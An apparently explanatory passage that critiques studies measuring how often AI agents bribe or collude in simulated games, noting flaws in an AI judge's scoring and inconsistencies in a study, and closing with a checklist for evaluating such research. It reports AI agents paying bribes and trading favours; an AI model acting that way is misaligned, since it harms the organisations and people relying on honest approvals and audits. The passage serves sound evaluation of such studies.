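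A judge that reads text may also score a description of corruption as taking part in it. Its scoring guide includes, as an example of bribery, a sentence about fuel smugglers paying off transport officers, which an agent could write when reporting a crime. The bribery game avoids this problem because the software records the transfer and the favour directly.

Two smaller inconsistencies make the human check harder to assess. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* says in one place that the raters saw which set of rules a segment came from, and in another that the interface hid it. Its project page gives 42,263 segments instead of 28,112, but exactly the same rates.

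The simulation gives anyone deploying an agent a reason to test that agent under their organisation's own rules for payments, approvals and audits, because a bribery rate measured under one set of rules may be badly wrong under another.

### Questions to ask about a published study

- Did the researchers include an arm without a payment, and did they choose who received payments instead of leaving it to the agents?
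- Did they check that the models understood the payoffs?
- Did they count pairs or groups as observations, or did they count rounds?
- How many games did they start, and what happened to refusals and unreadable answers?
- Did they publish the main comparison before running it, and how many other comparisons did they make?
- Does the result hold with other wordings, changed payoffs and at least one other model?
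- If an AI judge decided what counted as corrupt, did people check a random sample that included segments it had not flagged?
- How do the prompt, the tools and the rules differ from those of the agents that the conclusion is about?
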